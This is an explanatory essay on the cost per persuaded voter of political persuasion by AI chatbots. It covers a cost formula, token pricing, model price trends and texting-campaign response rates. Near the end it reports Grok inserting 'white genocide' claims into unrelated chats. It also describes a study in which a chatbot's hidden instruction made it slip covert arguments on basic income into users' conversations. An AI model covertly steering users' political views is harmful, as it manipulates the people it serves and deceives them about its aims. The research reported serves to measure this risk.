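# The cost of persuading a voter with AI conversation, and whether limits on campaign spending still work

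## Defining the cost of a persuaded voter

Political persuasion by AI conversation is the use of a language model, the kind of software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to argue for a candidate or policy in a separate conversation with each voter. These conversations can be short. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment on immigration policy in which the median conversation had about 100 words from the participant and 260 from the chatbot. When the researchers later advertised a chatbot on Meta's platforms, computing cost about five cents per conversation, and finding someone willing to talk cost about seventy times as much.

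Those prices matter to election law because many countries regulate campaigning through money. A spending cap legally limits what a candidate, party or outside group may spend on a campaign. A disclosure regime requires persuaders to reveal that a message is automated, who paid for it, or what it said. How much influence a capped budget can buy depends on the price of one persuaded voter, which is easy to define badly.

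### Persuasion and mobilisation

A campaign can gain votes by persuasion, which changes whom somebody supports, or by mobilisation, which gets an existing supporter to turn out. In a race tied at 1,000 votes each, mobilising one supporter makes it 1,001 to 1,000, while persuading one voter to switch sides makes it 1,001 to 999, a lead twice as large. Bailey, Hopkins and Rogers (2014), in *Unresponsive and Unpersuaded*, give this as the reason campaigns often have an especially strong incentive to persuade. Kalla and Broockman make the same calculation in *What Election Campaigns Need to Learn to Persuade Voters*, but add that the effect has to last through Election Day.

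For costing purposes, a persuaded voter is one net additional supporter of the advocated side as a result of the contact. The cost per persuaded voter is not the same as the cost per vote, because persuaded voters affect the margin differently. Someone who would otherwise have stayed at home adds one vote to the margin, someone who switches from the other side adds two, and someone who is persuaded but doesn't vote adds none.

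Persuasion is also harder to measure. In the United States, public records show who voted but not how they voted, so researchers rely on surveys, which can mislead if campaign contact affects who responds. Bailey and colleagues analysed a 2008 effort in Wisconsin on behalf of Barack Obama, in which a liberal organisation randomly assigned 56,000 registered voters to various mixes of doorstep visits, phone calls and mail, or to no contact. Only 12,442 completed the follow-up survey. Among people with no record of voting since 2000, assignment to a visit cut the chance of responding by 3.9 percentage points. This made the canvassed respondents more habitual voters than the uncanvassed ones, so anyone who looked only at respondents would have wrongly concluded that the visits had raised turnout.

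A chatbot can change some people's preferences and make others more likely to vote. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) had chatbots argue for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump before the 2024 presidential election. The pro-Harris chatbot raised Harris supporters' stated likelihood of voting by about 2.4 points on a 100-point scale but had no detectable effect on Trump supporters' stated likelihood of voting. Changes of preference came mostly from people who had initially favored the other candidate. An estimate that pools the two effects will count people who already agreed with the chatbot as persuaded.

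### Why a persuaded voter is an average

A conversation changed someone's vote if that person voted differently than they would have without it. EGAP's *10 Things You Need to Know About Causal Inference*, a methods guide for experimenters, uses Y_i(1) for person i's choice after the conversation and Y_i(0) for their choice without it. The effect on that person is Y_i(1) − Y_i(0), but nobody can observe both terms. Researchers can still estimate the average effect over a group, because the average of the differences equals the difference between the averages, and they can estimate each average from different people.

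A randomised experiment can estimate how many voters a chatbot persuades. Suppose 2,000 voters sign up, and a coin toss assigns half of them to a chatbot promoting a candidate and half to a chat about gardening. As EGAP's *10 Strategies for Figuring out whether X Causes Y* explains, random assignment removes any systematic link between who gets the treatment and everything else that could affect the outcome, including factors nobody measured. Afterwards, 520 of the 1,000 voters in the political group support the candidate, compared with 480 in the gardening group. The treatment effect is 4 percentage points, or an estimated 40 persuaded voters per thousand conversations.

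Most of the 520 would have supported the candidate anyway, and no one can tell from the data which forty were persuaded. The chatbot may also have persuaded more than forty people. It could have won over 140 and driven away 100, for the same net gain of forty. EGAP gives an extreme example in which a treatment moves every man one way and every woman the other, so the average effect is zero even though everyone changed.

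The average effect can also be negative. Bailey and colleagues estimate that the doorstep visits in Wisconsin reduced Obama's support by one to two points, a result on the border of statistical significance. Such a campaign has no cost per persuaded voter, because spending more loses votes.

A less obvious error is to treat points on a rating scale as percentages of voters. Participants in the study by Lin and colleagues rated their preference between the candidates from 0 to 100. According to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, Harris voters who talked to the pro-Trump chatbot moved almost four points towards him. In Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Are Shockingly Good at Political Persuasion*, David Rand, a senior author, describes the overall shift as "a couple of percentage points". But a four-point shift on a rating scale might mean that everyone's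 preference weakened slightly and no one changed their vote. Calculating the cost of a persuaded voter requires the share of people whose choice changed.

Lin and colleagues asked separately about voting intention. Participants who talked to the pro-Harris chatbot were 3.1 points more likely to say they would vote for Harris than those who talked to the pro-Trump one. That figure compares two chatbots supporting opposing candidates, whereas a campaign wants to know what it gains over saying nothing. The before-and-after change among people who talked to the pro-Harris chatbot was smaller, at 2.1 points, and is weaker evidence because there was no comparison with an untreated group.

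### Receiving a message and accepting it

Experiments of this kind recruit people who have agreed to take part, whereas campaigns have to win that agreement themselves. The standard way of thinking about this difference comes from the political scientist John Zaller. Zaller (1991), in *Information, Values, and Opinion*, treated opinion change as two steps, in which a person receives a political message and then accepts or rejects it. His 1992 book built this into the receive-accept-sample (RAS) model, where "sample" refers to the considerations that come to mind when a pollster asks a question. *Testing the RAS Model*, a study of free trade in the 1988 Canadian election, stresses that the steps work differently. Reception depends above all on how closely someone follows politics, while acceptance depends on how the message fits what the person already believes and values.

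Getting a voter to open a chatbot and persuading them once they do are separate steps, and one number cannot measure both. A chatbot that argues very well is still useless to a campaign that cannot get anybody to open it. Chen and colleagues' main complaint about earlier research is that it measured how persuasive models were once people were reading them and left out the cost of getting them to read. Researchers can fix this by measuring the cost of attention in the field, where a persuader has to pay for it, and the effect of the conversation in an experiment, where random assignment makes it possible to identify.

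The cost and the effect must be measured for the same people. The Wisconsin organisation reached only 20% of the voters it tried to canvass. If each attempt had cost $2, each doorstep conversation would have cost $10, and an analyst who divided the $2 by the effect of a completed conversation would have underestimated the cost per persuaded voter by a factor of five. Dividing the cost of showing someone an advertisement for a chatbot by the effect of talking to it would be the same mistake.

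In *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out*, Zaller (2012) holds that the core model remains sound, but he cites evidence that partisans who adopt their leaders' positions give those positions little weight when they choose a candidate: "They parrot the party line, but do not vote it." Zaller was writing about cues from politicians, and chatbots may work differently. Still, Chen and colleagues measured stated support for a policy, which can shift without a similar shift in votes.

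### The formula

These pieces combine into one expression:

C = (A + I) / (E × F × D)

- C is the cost of one persuaded voter.
- A, the attention cost, is what the persuader pays to get one voter into a conversation.
- I, the inference cost, is what it costs to run the trained model for that conversation.
- E is the immediate effect, written as a share, so that 8 percentage points is 0.08.
- F, the field discount, is the fraction of E that survives under real campaign conditions.
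- D is the share of the effect left on election day.

The numerator is the price of a conversation, and the denominator is the fraction of a persuaded voter that each conversation yields. Chen and colleagues' estimate of $48 to $74 per persuaded voter for chatbots comes from the same division, with F set to 1.

Their immigration experiment provides some direct evidence on D. Support for in-state college tuition for illegal immigrants rose by about 13 points immediately after the conversation and was still about 5 points higher five weeks later, which puts D near 0.38 for that interval. Talking to voters closer to the election leaves less time for the effect to fade, but Kalla and Broockman report that tactics that work early in a campaign usually stop working as the election approaches. A campaign that waits may therefore improve D but worsen E.

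F is much less certain. Chen and colleagues asked 12 academics and campaign practitioners how much of an effect from their survey experiments would survive in a YouTube advertisement that viewers could not skip. The answers ranged from 1% to 60%, with a median of 14%, but they were about video, not conversation. Chatbots have separate reasons to lose some of their effect outside a study. People whom the researchers recruited through Prolific, a paid survey platform, engaged more readily than people who came from Meta advertisements. *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?* (Hedrih, 2026) suggests that participants who know they are in a scientific study may also assume the chatbot is neutral. Real voters also hear from the other side.

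In an invented example, a campaign pays $2.90 to bring a voter into a conversation and 10 cents to run the model, so each conversation costs $3. The immediate effect is 8 percentage points, a quarter of that remains in the field, and half of the remainder lasts until the vote. Multiplying 0.08 by 0.25 by 0.5 gives 0.01, or one persuaded voter per hundred conversations, so each persuaded voter costs $300.

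All of this is marginal cost, the cost of one more conversation once the system is running. Set-up costs, such as building the chat page and writing and testing the model's instructions, are extra. Chen and colleagues ran four pilot studies and read the transcripts before settling on their instructions. Suppose set-up costs the invented campaign $100,000. Over 10,000 conversations, which yield 100 persuaded voters, that adds $1,000 per persuaded voter. Over a million conversations, it adds $10. Low marginal cost therefore favours whoever can operate at scale, and a regulator who sees only one of the two figures will misjudge the total. A policy brief from Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec, proposes that Canada standardise how campaigns report the development and operating costs of chatbots.

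The terms do not matter equally. The table changes each one tenfold in the example and leaves the others alone.

| Term | Starting value | C if the term falls tenfold | C if the term rises tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention cost (A) | $2.90 | $39 | $2,910 |
| Inference cost (I) | $0.10 | $291 | $390 |
| Immediate effect (E) | 0.08 | $3,000 | $30, but only if 80 people in 100 changed sides |
| Field discount (F) | 0.25 | $3,000 | Impossible; $75 at the ceiling of 1 |
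| Share left on election day (D) | 0.5 | $3,000 | Impossible; $150 at the ceiling of 1 |

A tenfold fall in the price of computing, the change that gets the most attention, would save this campaign $9 per persuaded voter, and even free computing would leave the cost at $290. The terms on the bottom line can raise the cost far more than they can lower it, because two of them cannot exceed 1 and the third is far below 1. E could still rise somewhat. The 2025 experiments found chatbots about as persuasive as campaign advertisements, but *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found that newer models were more persuasive than the advertisements. Doubling E would only halve the cost, however, while the experts' estimates of F put the cost per persuaded voter in this example anywhere from $7,500, using the lowest estimate, to $125,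 using the highest.

The cost of attention, A, depends on whether the persuader has to buy each voter's time. In the example, inference makes up only a thirtieth of the price of a conversation, and it will remain a small part of the price for any persuader who has to buy that time. For a persuader who doesn't, such as the operator of a chatbot that people already open every day for other reasons, A is close to zero. The same persuaded voter then costs $10, and a tenfold fall in the price of computing reduces that to $1.

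## Pricing the model's side of a conversation

The example above assumed that inference costs a round 10 cents a conversation. Calculating a real figure requires a price list and a count of tokens, the units of text that AI companies charge for. A token is about three quarters of an English word. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, sets separate prices for input (the text a model reads), cached input (text it has processed recently and can reuse) and output (the text it writes). It multiplies each token count by its price and adds up the results. Anthropic, which makes Claude, charges in the same way, and its price list, *Pricing*, sets output at five times the price of input.

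### Counting the tokens

A language model does not store a conversation between replies. Each time the voter sends a message, the campaign's software sends the model the campaign's instructions, everything both sides have written so far, and the new message. The campaign pays for all of that text as input each time.

Suppose the instructions are S tokens long, each message from the voter is u tokens, each reply is r tokens, and the model replies n times. If the voter writes first, then:

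Output tokens = n × r

Input tokens = n × S + u × n(n + 1)/2 + r × n(n − 1)/2

The model reads the instructions n times, the voter's first message n times, the second n − 1 times, and so on. The last two terms grow roughly with the square of the number of replies, so doubling the length of a conversation more than doubles its cost.

Caching removes most of that growth. The provider stores the text it has already processed and charges much less to read it again. On Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's top generally available model, ordinary input costs $8 per million tokens and a cached re-read costs $0.20. Storing the text costs $10 per million, a quarter more than ordinary input, and the cheapest storage lasts five minutes. A voter who takes longer than that to reply costs the campaign slightly more than one who answers promptly, because the campaign must pay to store the text again.

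### Two conversations at current prices

Two experiments give realistic conversation lengths, one short and one long. In the second survey experiment by Chen and colleagues, on immigration, transgender rights and the minimum wage, the median conversation had five messages from the chatbot, totalling 281 words, and four from the participant, totalling 89. The longer conversations come from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which compared AI systems with human persuaders ranging from crowd workers to champion debaters. The AI averaged 294 words per reply, and the median conversation had six exchanges and took 14 minutes. Each exchange therefore took a little over two minutes, well within the cache's five-minute lifetime.

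The calculation assumes that the campaign's instructions are 1,000 tokens long, or about 750 words, and that voters' messages in the long exchange are about 30 tokens each, as they are in the short one.

In the long exchange, the first request contains 1,030 tokens. The second adds the model's 392-token reply and another 30-token message, making 1,452, and the sixth contains 3,140. The six requests total 12,510 input tokens, of which 9,370 are repeated from earlier requests. In the short exchange, the chatbot sends the first message, so the first request contains only the instructions, and the five requests total 6,050 input tokens.

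The table shows the cost of both on Fable 5.2, which costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, and on Claude Haiku 5.5, Anthropic's cheapest current model, which costs $0.10 and $0.50.

| | Short exchange | Long exchange |
|---|---|---|
| Replies | 5 | 6 |
| Output tokens | 375 | 2,352 |
| Input tokens, new | 1,420 | 3,140 |
| Input tokens, re-read | 4,630 | 9,370 |
| Haiku 5.5, no caching | 0.08 cents | 0.24 cents |
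| Haiku 5.5, with caching | 0.04 cents | 0.17 cents |
| Fable 5.2, no caching | 6.3 cents | 19.4 cents |
| Fable 5.2, with caching | 3.0 cents | 12.7 cents |

A million long conversations with caching would cost about $1,700 on Haiku and $127,000 on Fable. The totals are nearly the same at OpenAI's prices. GPT-6 Luna, its cheap model, is priced the same as Haiku. Its flagship, GPT-6.2 Astra, matches Fable on input and output but costs $0.40 instead of $0.20 for cached input, which adds about a fifth of a cent to each long conversation. Providers usually set a minimum length for caching, and a very short conversation may fall below it, so the uncached figures are safer for short conversations.

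Chen and colleagues put the cost at about five cents per conversation, a useful check on the formula. Claude Sonnet 4, a mid-priced model from 2025, costs $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, so the short exchange would cost 2.4 cents without caching. Instructions of about 2,700 tokens instead of 1,000 would close the gap. The formula seems to give the right order of magnitude, but an analyst who doesn't know how long a campaign's instructions are could easily be off by a factor of two.

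Counting the words in a finished transcript once and multiplying by the list price is a common mistake that underestimates the cost. For the long exchange on Fable, this method gives 10 cents, which is about half the true cost without caching and about a fifth too low with it. The error grows in longer conversations. If the same conversation ran to twenty replies, the method would give 33 cents, while the real bill would be $1.12 without caching or 42 cents with it.

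### Reasoning, searches and voice

The bill can exceed these figures, partly because many models write out a chain of reasoning before they reply, which the voter never sees but the campaign may still pay for. Google bills this "thinking" as output. At Fable's output price, 1,000 tokens of reasoning before each of six replies would add 24 cents, nearly tripling the cost of the long exchange.

Web searches cost extra. Anthropic and OpenAI both charge $10 per thousand searches, or one cent each, plus the cost of processing the results. A single search costs about six times as much as the whole long exchange on Haiku. Anthropic also counts search results as input on later turns, so a long article retrieved early in a conversation adds to the cost of later turns. A campaign can avoid most of this cost by putting the facts it wants in the model's instructions. With caching, adding 4,000 tokens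 of briefing material would raise the cost of the long exchange on Fable by 4.4 cents.

The conversion from words to tokens is also approximate. Anthropic changed how its models divide text into tokens with Claude Opus 4.7, and the same text may now use up to 35% more tokens. That could raise the cost of the long exchange on Fable from 12.7 cents to about 17. The same conversation can therefore cost different amounts on two Claude models with the same price per token.

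Voice costs more than text on current price lists. OpenAI charges $0.05 per active minute for GPT-Live, its voice service, and $0.02 per minute on standby, so a ten-minute call costs up to 50 cents. Any other model the service uses during the call costs extra. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Live model costs $0.005 per minute of incoming audio and $0.018 per minute of outgoing audio, or about 14 cents for a ten-minute call in which the model talks half the time. Neither figure includes the phone line. At OpenAI's rate, the call costs about four times as much as the long text exchange on Fable and 300 times as much as the same exchange on Haiku.

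The campaign in the earlier example paid $2.90 for each voter's attention. Switching from Haiku to Fable for the long exchange would raise its total cost per conversation by about 4%, so Fable would lower the cost per persuaded voter if it were more than 4% more persuasive. Such a campaign has little reason to save money on the model or on the length of its replies, especially since Hackenburg and colleagues found that longer, denser replies persuade more. For a persuader who gets attention for free, Fable would have to be about 77 times as persuasive as Haiku to match Haiku's cost per persuaded voter.

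### How fast prices are falling

Claims about falling AI prices often mix up several quantities. The price of a fixed level of ability, for example, can fall quickly even while the best models become more expensive. In 2025, the research group Epoch AI took the scores of well-known models on six standard tests and tracked the price of the cheapest model that could match each score. Matching GPT-4 on a set of PhD-level science questions cost $37.50 per million tokens in March 2023 and 12 cents by December 2024. Epoch AI estimated that this price fell 40-fold per year, and its estimates for all the scores it tracked ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold per year. The fastest falls were the most recent, and the group was unsure whether they would continue.

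In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) later estimated a slower decline, with the price of a given benchmark score falling 5-fold to 10-fold per year between April 2024 and November 2025. They regressed the logarithm of cost on date and score, so the coefficient on date shows how quickly the same score gets cheaper. One reason for the lower figure is that they priced the whole test instead of a single token. If a new model's tokens cost half as much but it uses four times as many, the task costs twice as much. They also included many more models and left out the first years of the market, when prices may have fallen unusually fast.

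For political conversation, the better method depends on whether the model reasons before it replies. If it doesn't, the price per token is a reasonable guide to the price of the conversation, because a 294-word reply is the same length whichever model writes it. If it does, Gundlach and colleagues' approach is better. However, neither study used a test of persuasion, and the rate of price decline varied with the level of ability. The price fell 31-fold per year among models with the highest science scores, but 1.7-fold among those with the lowest. It would be a mistake to apply either rate to a conversation of fixed persuasiveness without evidence on which level of ability persuasion needs.

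Some of the decline comes from better technology and some from competition, and the part from competition could reverse. To separate them, Gundlach and colleagues looked at open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Many companies can host the same model, so competition should keep its price close to the cost of computing. They attribute about a 1.3-fold annual fall in price to cheaper hardware and roughly a threefold fall to more efficient algorithms. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reuses their algorithmic estimate for the science questions, 3.22-fold, with a 90% interval from 1.54 to 6.75. Multiplying the hardware and algorithmic factors gives a technical decline of about fourfold per year, with a lot of uncertainty.

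Another approach is to track the price of a whole class of models, whose abilities improve over time. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, found that token prices halved every 1.10 years for economy models and every 1.55 years for mid-priced ones. These annual falls of 47% and 36% are far smaller than the fall in the price of fixed ability, because buyers in each class were also getting better models. An exponential trend explained only 19% of the variation in price for economy models and 3% for flagships. Du's classes are also rather unreliable. He defines them partly by price, which limits how far the price within a class can move, and he lists GPT-4 as a flagship but uses its $30 launch price to illustrate the decline in the mid-priced class.

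Since then, prices at the bottom of the market have fallen faster than Du's trend. On July 30, 2026, OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna, then its cheapest model, by 80%. OpenAI attributed the cut to years of improvements, while Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) points to pressure from cheaper Chinese open-weight models. The input price then halved with the next version of Luna. The price of Anthropic's cheapest model fell by 90% when Haiku 5.5 replaced Haiku 4.5.

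The table gives list prices per million tokens, input first and then output.

| | Earlier model | Current model |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, cheapest | Haiku 4.5: $1 / $5 | Haiku 5.5: $0.10 / $0.50 |
| OpenAI, cheapest | GPT-5.6 Luna at launch: $1 / $6 | GPT-6 Luna: $0.10 / $0.50 |
| Anthropic, flagship | Opus 4.1: $15 / $75 | Fable 5.2: $8 / $40 |
| OpenAI, flagship | GPT-5.2: $1.75 / $14 | GPT-6.2 Astra: $8 / $40 |
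| OpenAI, flagship (alternative) | GPT-5.2 Pro: $21 / $168 | GPT-6.2 Astra: $8 / $40 |

OpenAI appears twice among the flagships because whether its price rose or fell depends on which older model Astra is compared with. When GPT-5.2 came out in December 2025, TestingCatalog (2025) reported prices for both a standard and a Pro version. Astra's input price is more than four times the standard version's but less than half of Pro's. OpenAI has listed Astra's predecessor under the name GPT-6 Pro, which favours the comparison with Pro, but a writer who wanted to show that AI was getting more expensive could choose the standard version and still quote only accurate numbers.

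The newest model's price is therefore a poor guide to the trend. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra at $10 and $50, several times the price of its earlier standard models, but a campaign that was happy with its existing chatbot did not have to switch. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running frontier models rose 3-fold to 18-fold per year while a fixed level of performance became much cheaper. The relevant price for forecasting inference cost is that of the cheapest model that persuades well enough.

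Roytburg (2026), in *The latest ‘crack in the thesis’ for the trillion-dollar AI boom*, reports data from Ramp, a corporate spending platform, showing that the effective price American firms paid per million tokens fell from $1.15 in March 2026 to $0.68 in September. Ramp's chief economist attributed the 41% drop partly to price cuts and partly to customers switching to simpler models. Between early August and September, the share of usage going to frontier models fell from about 53% to 45%. The drop in the effective price is good evidence that firms are spending less per token, but it would have happened even with list prices unchanged if enough firms had switched to cheaper models.

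### Prices that may not last

A provider's current price may be a temporary discount. Google sells Gemini 3.7 Flash for $0.75 per million input tokens and $3.75 per million output tokens until the end of 2026, and both prices double on January 1, 2027. OpenAI's price cut for GPT-5.6 Sol, from $5 to $4 for input and from $30 to $20 for output, was also promotional, according to *Sol now costs over 20% less*, a post on its developer forum. An estimate for a 2027 campaign that used Google's current prices would understate the model's cost by half.

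Temporary prices sometimes become permanent. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price* reports that Anthropic launched Claude Sonnet 5 at an introductory $2 per million input tokens, announced that the price would rise to $3 on September 1, and cancelled the increase three weeks before that date. An analyst should therefore calculate the cost at both the promotional and the regular price, and say which price a conclusion depends on.

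It is harder to tell whether a provider is selling below cost, since providers don't generally publish their cost per token. A low price isn't enough evidence, because better algorithms also lower prices. Some prices plainly don't reflect cost. Google, for example, offers limited use of Gemini 3.7 Flash for free and can use the content to improve its products. For paid models, the best available check is what independent companies charge to host an open-weight model of similar ability. These companies have less reason to subsidise the model, and a persuader could switch to it if a commercial provider raised its prices. So far, only 3.6% of businesses on Ramp's platform use open-source or Chinese models.

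Discounts for slower service can also mislead. Anthropic halves its prices for batches of requests that can wait, which suits a campaign drafting a million emails overnight. A voter in conversation expects a prompt reply, so the full price applies. Discounts also matter when designing a charge on computing, because a charge set as a percentage of the price, unlike one set per token, would shrink with every promotion.

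## Pricing the voter's attention

A campaign usually starts conversations with voters by sending texts or buying advertisements until somebody responds. A company whose chatbot people already use doesn't need to do this, so campaigns have also begun trying to influence what those chatbots tell voters.

### Conversations by text message

In the 2026 US elections, a growing number of campaigns used AI to text with voters. According to a Republican strategist in NPR's *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI*, in almost all cases a person writes and sends the first message, and the model takes over when the voter replies. At Convos, one of the vendors, the campaign supplies the candidate's biography, policies and event details, and the model answers from that material, according to Campaigns & Elections' *A Startup Wants Voters to Text With an AI Agent*. CBS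 News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) reports that these systems can hold thousands of conversations a day. Ace Parsi, a Democratic candidate for Congress in West Virginia, used one even though he calls himself "personally pretty against AI".

Before Wisconsin's Supreme Court election in April 2026, a group called Defend Our Courts used Convos to text undecided voters on behalf of the liberal candidate, Chris Taylor. According to Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026), the group said that more than 1.1 million people received texts and over 10,000 responded. That is a response rate of about 0.9%. KSL's *Political campaigns are using AI to talk you into voting for candidates* describes the 10,000 responses as conversations and says they took place in less than three weeks.

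Taylor won easily, but her victory is no evidence that the texts worked. In late March, WisPolitics' *Taylor outspends Lazar 15-1 in court race* (2026) reported spending of more than $5.6 million by Taylor and her allies and about $374,000 by her opponent's side.

Vector Political, another vendor, reports a similar yield. One of its partners told NPR that the company had sent 2.5 million texts in 2026 and had 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, or 0.8 to 1.2 per hundred texts. NPR also gives a response rate of 5–10%, which would mean at least 125,000 replies if every text went to a different person. The conversation count may be lower because the company texted the same people repeatedly, or because it counts only longer exchanges. According to NPR, 10–20% of those who respond exchange ten or more texts, which would be 12,500 to 50,000 people, a range that includes the company's count.

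Figures from a third vendor, aKillion, also suggest that many replies never become conversations. Mitchell (2026), in *aKillion & Subtext launch AI texting tool for campaigns*, reports a 2% response rate on nearly 71,000 texts, or about 1,400 responses. The companies said that nearly 14% of the people who engaged became donors, making 115 contributions. If each donor gave once, about 820 people engaged, or 1.2 per hundred texts. Some of the other respondents may have asked the campaign to stop texting them, although the companies say only that the opt-out rate was below 1%. An analyst estimating the cost of a texting campaign should therefore assume about one conversation per hundred texts unless the vendor explains what it counts.

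The price of a text varies by supplier. Scale to Win, which serves progressive groups, charges 1.5 cents per segment of up to 160 characters. RumbleUp's *The #1 Peer-to-Peer Texting Platform for Campaigns and Organizations* lists 2 cents. GoodParty.org's price page, *Text Messaging*, lists 3.5 cents per message after the first 5,000. The table divides the lowest and highest of these prices by each reply rate, assuming each person gets one text.

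| | Per hundred texts | Texts needed for one | Cost at 1.5 cents a text | Cost at 3.5 cents a text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wisconsin, replies | 0.9 | 110 | $1.65 | $3.85 |
| Vector Political, conversations (low) | 0.8 | 125 | $1.88 | $4.38 |
| Vector Political, conversations (high) | 1.2 | 83 | $1.25 | $2.92 |
| aKillion, all responses | 2.0 | 50 | $0.75 | $1.75 |
| aKillion, people who engaged | 1.2 | 87 | $1.30 | $3.03 |

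The lower prices are slight underestimates. The invitation that Wisconsin Public Radio quotes is longer than 160 characters, so it would take two segments and cost $3.30 per reply at Scale to Win's rate. An AI vendor may also charge for its software, although large senders can negotiate discounts. Even so, the figures for texting are close to the roughly $3.50 per conversation that Chen and colleagues paid to recruit people through Meta advertisements.

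### What AI makes cheaper, and what it doesn't

The campaign also pays to deliver the model's replies. The long exchange in the previous section had six replies of 294 words, each filling about 12 segments. At 1.5 cents a segment, delivering all six would cost about $1.08. RumbleUp sells multimedia messages of up to 2,000 characters for 5 cents, which would reduce the total to 30 cents. Generating the replies costs 0.17 cents on Claude Haiku 5.5 and 12.7 cents on Claude Fable 5.2, so delivery costs more than inference on either model. It is simplest to include the delivery cost in the attention cost, A.

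Delivery charges and the medium both give campaigns a reason to keep replies short. Convos' chief executive, Tom Carroll, told NPR that its bots open with a sentence, an introduction and a question. This brevity may make them less persuasive, since chatbots in experiments are more persuasive when their replies are long and dense.

AI removes much of the labor cost of answering voters' texts but doesn't change the cost of getting a reply. *Best P2P Texting Platforms* lists Scale to Win's full service, in which the company recruits people to send messages and answer replies, at 6 cents per text. That is 4.5 cents more than sending alone, or about $5 per reply at Wisconsin's response rate. Carroll argues in Campaigns & Elections' *Political SMS Solved Scale. But Not Replies* that campaigns have largely worked out how to send texts in bulk but struggle when thousands of people answer. He sells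 a product that handles those replies, but the price difference supports his point.

The cost of getting a reply may rise. Jessica Alter, who chairs a group that helps Democratic campaigns with digital marketing, told NPR that political texting worked until campaigns overused it. Campaigns & Elections reports that voters are tuning out and that Apple now lets users filter unsolicited texts out of their main inbox. If the reply rate fell from 1% to 0.5%, the cost of getting each reply would double, adding far more than cheaper inference could save.

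In Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (2026), a Republican operative says AI agents that phone voters are on the horizon. Scale to Win charges 4 cents per outbound call, so if one person in twenty answered, each answered call would cost 80 cents before any charge for the voice model. Legal limits could matter more than the price, since federal regulators acted against AI-voiced robocalls in 2024 after some imitated Joe Biden's voice.

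### When the persuader already has an audience

The company that runs a popular chatbot doesn't have to invite anyone to a conversation. In May 2025, Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about unrelated subjects, including baseball and sinus treatments. People noticed almost at once, but a company that wanted to influence an election would presumably try to be more subtle.

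In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested whether a chatbot service they built could covertly change its users' political views. The service ran on DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5 and had features such as web search and voice. They emailed 4.97 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. Although the study paid participants, only 4,423 people enrolled, fewer than one in a thousand of those emailed.

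Participants spent four weeks getting used to the service. The researchers randomly assigned 3,160 of them to three groups for the next eight weeks. For 1,422 people, the chatbot had a hidden instruction to argue against their view on universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone. Another 1,106 used an ordinary chatbot. The remaining 632 also used an ordinary chatbot but had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

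The chatbot's hidden instruction was to look for moments when the user was already discussing a related topic, such as jobs, taxes or automation, and to add one or two sentences of argument, at most once per conversation. The researchers chose basic income because few Americans have firm views on it and it fits naturally into conversations about money. They also paid participants $4 for each week they had at least ten conversations. Each of these choices should have made stealth persuasion easier.

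The table shows the results, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers vary. The yes-or-no item counts anyone who supports a payment of $1,500 a month as a vote for it and everyone else as a vote against.

| | Eight weeks of stealth persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in attitude, standard deviations | 0.034 (0.00 to 0.07) | 0.36 (0.31 to 0.41) |
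| Shift on the yes-or-no item, percentage points | 1 (−1.6 to 3.7) | 21 (16.9 to 24.9) |
| Median words about basic income per conversation | 54 | 212 |

The open conversation moved attitudes about ten times as far as eight weeks of stealth persuasion. The stealth effect on attitudes was statistically significant on the researchers' planned one-sided test, but the effect was indistinguishable from zero on the yes-or-no item, the one that matters for counting persuaded voters.

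### Why free access did not make persuasion free

One reason is that basic income seldom came up. The researchers had expected nearly everyone in the stealth group to encounter it at least once, but after five weeks only a third had. They then added an economics story to the daily news digest and suggested economic topics on the home page for all groups. By the end, 60% of the stealth group had encountered basic income, but the chatbot mentioned it in only about 3.4% of their conversations.

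Low exposure explains only a small part of the gap. The hidden instruction raised the share of people who heard at least one argument for the assigned side by 51 percentage points. Dividing the average effect by 0.51 gives an estimated effect of 0.068 standard deviations on the people it reached. Low exposure therefore accounts for a factor of about two in the gap, and the effect of the open conversation is still about five times as large as the effect on those people.

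A likely reason is that a brief aside is weak persuasion. The chatbots in earlier experiments made a sustained case, with facts and answers to objections. Repeating the aside did not seem to help either. Velez and colleagues used participants' earlier conversations to predict who would give the chatbot the most openings. The third of participants with the most predicted openings heard 2.4 times as many arguments as the third with the fewest, but were no more persuaded. The weekly surveys showed no clear sign that the effect was growing.

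Fading may also have reduced the measured effect. Among people whose conversations had offered an opening in the 24 hours before the final survey, the stealth effect was 0.099 standard deviations, nearly three times the overall figure. This is weak evidence because those people were not a random group. A pilot on the same platform found clearer signs of fading. Researchers randomly assigned people to a chatbot that praised social media's effects on mental health or one that gave a balanced account, and encouraged them to discuss the subject. The chatbot that praised social media moved attitudes by 0.17 standard deviations compared with the balanced one. The difference was 0.10 three weeks later, and by the end of the main experiment it was 0.03 and no longer statistically significant.

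The pilot and a separate survey experiment also make it less likely that the chatbot was bad at persuading. In the survey experiment, both models argued openly about basic income and produced large effects.

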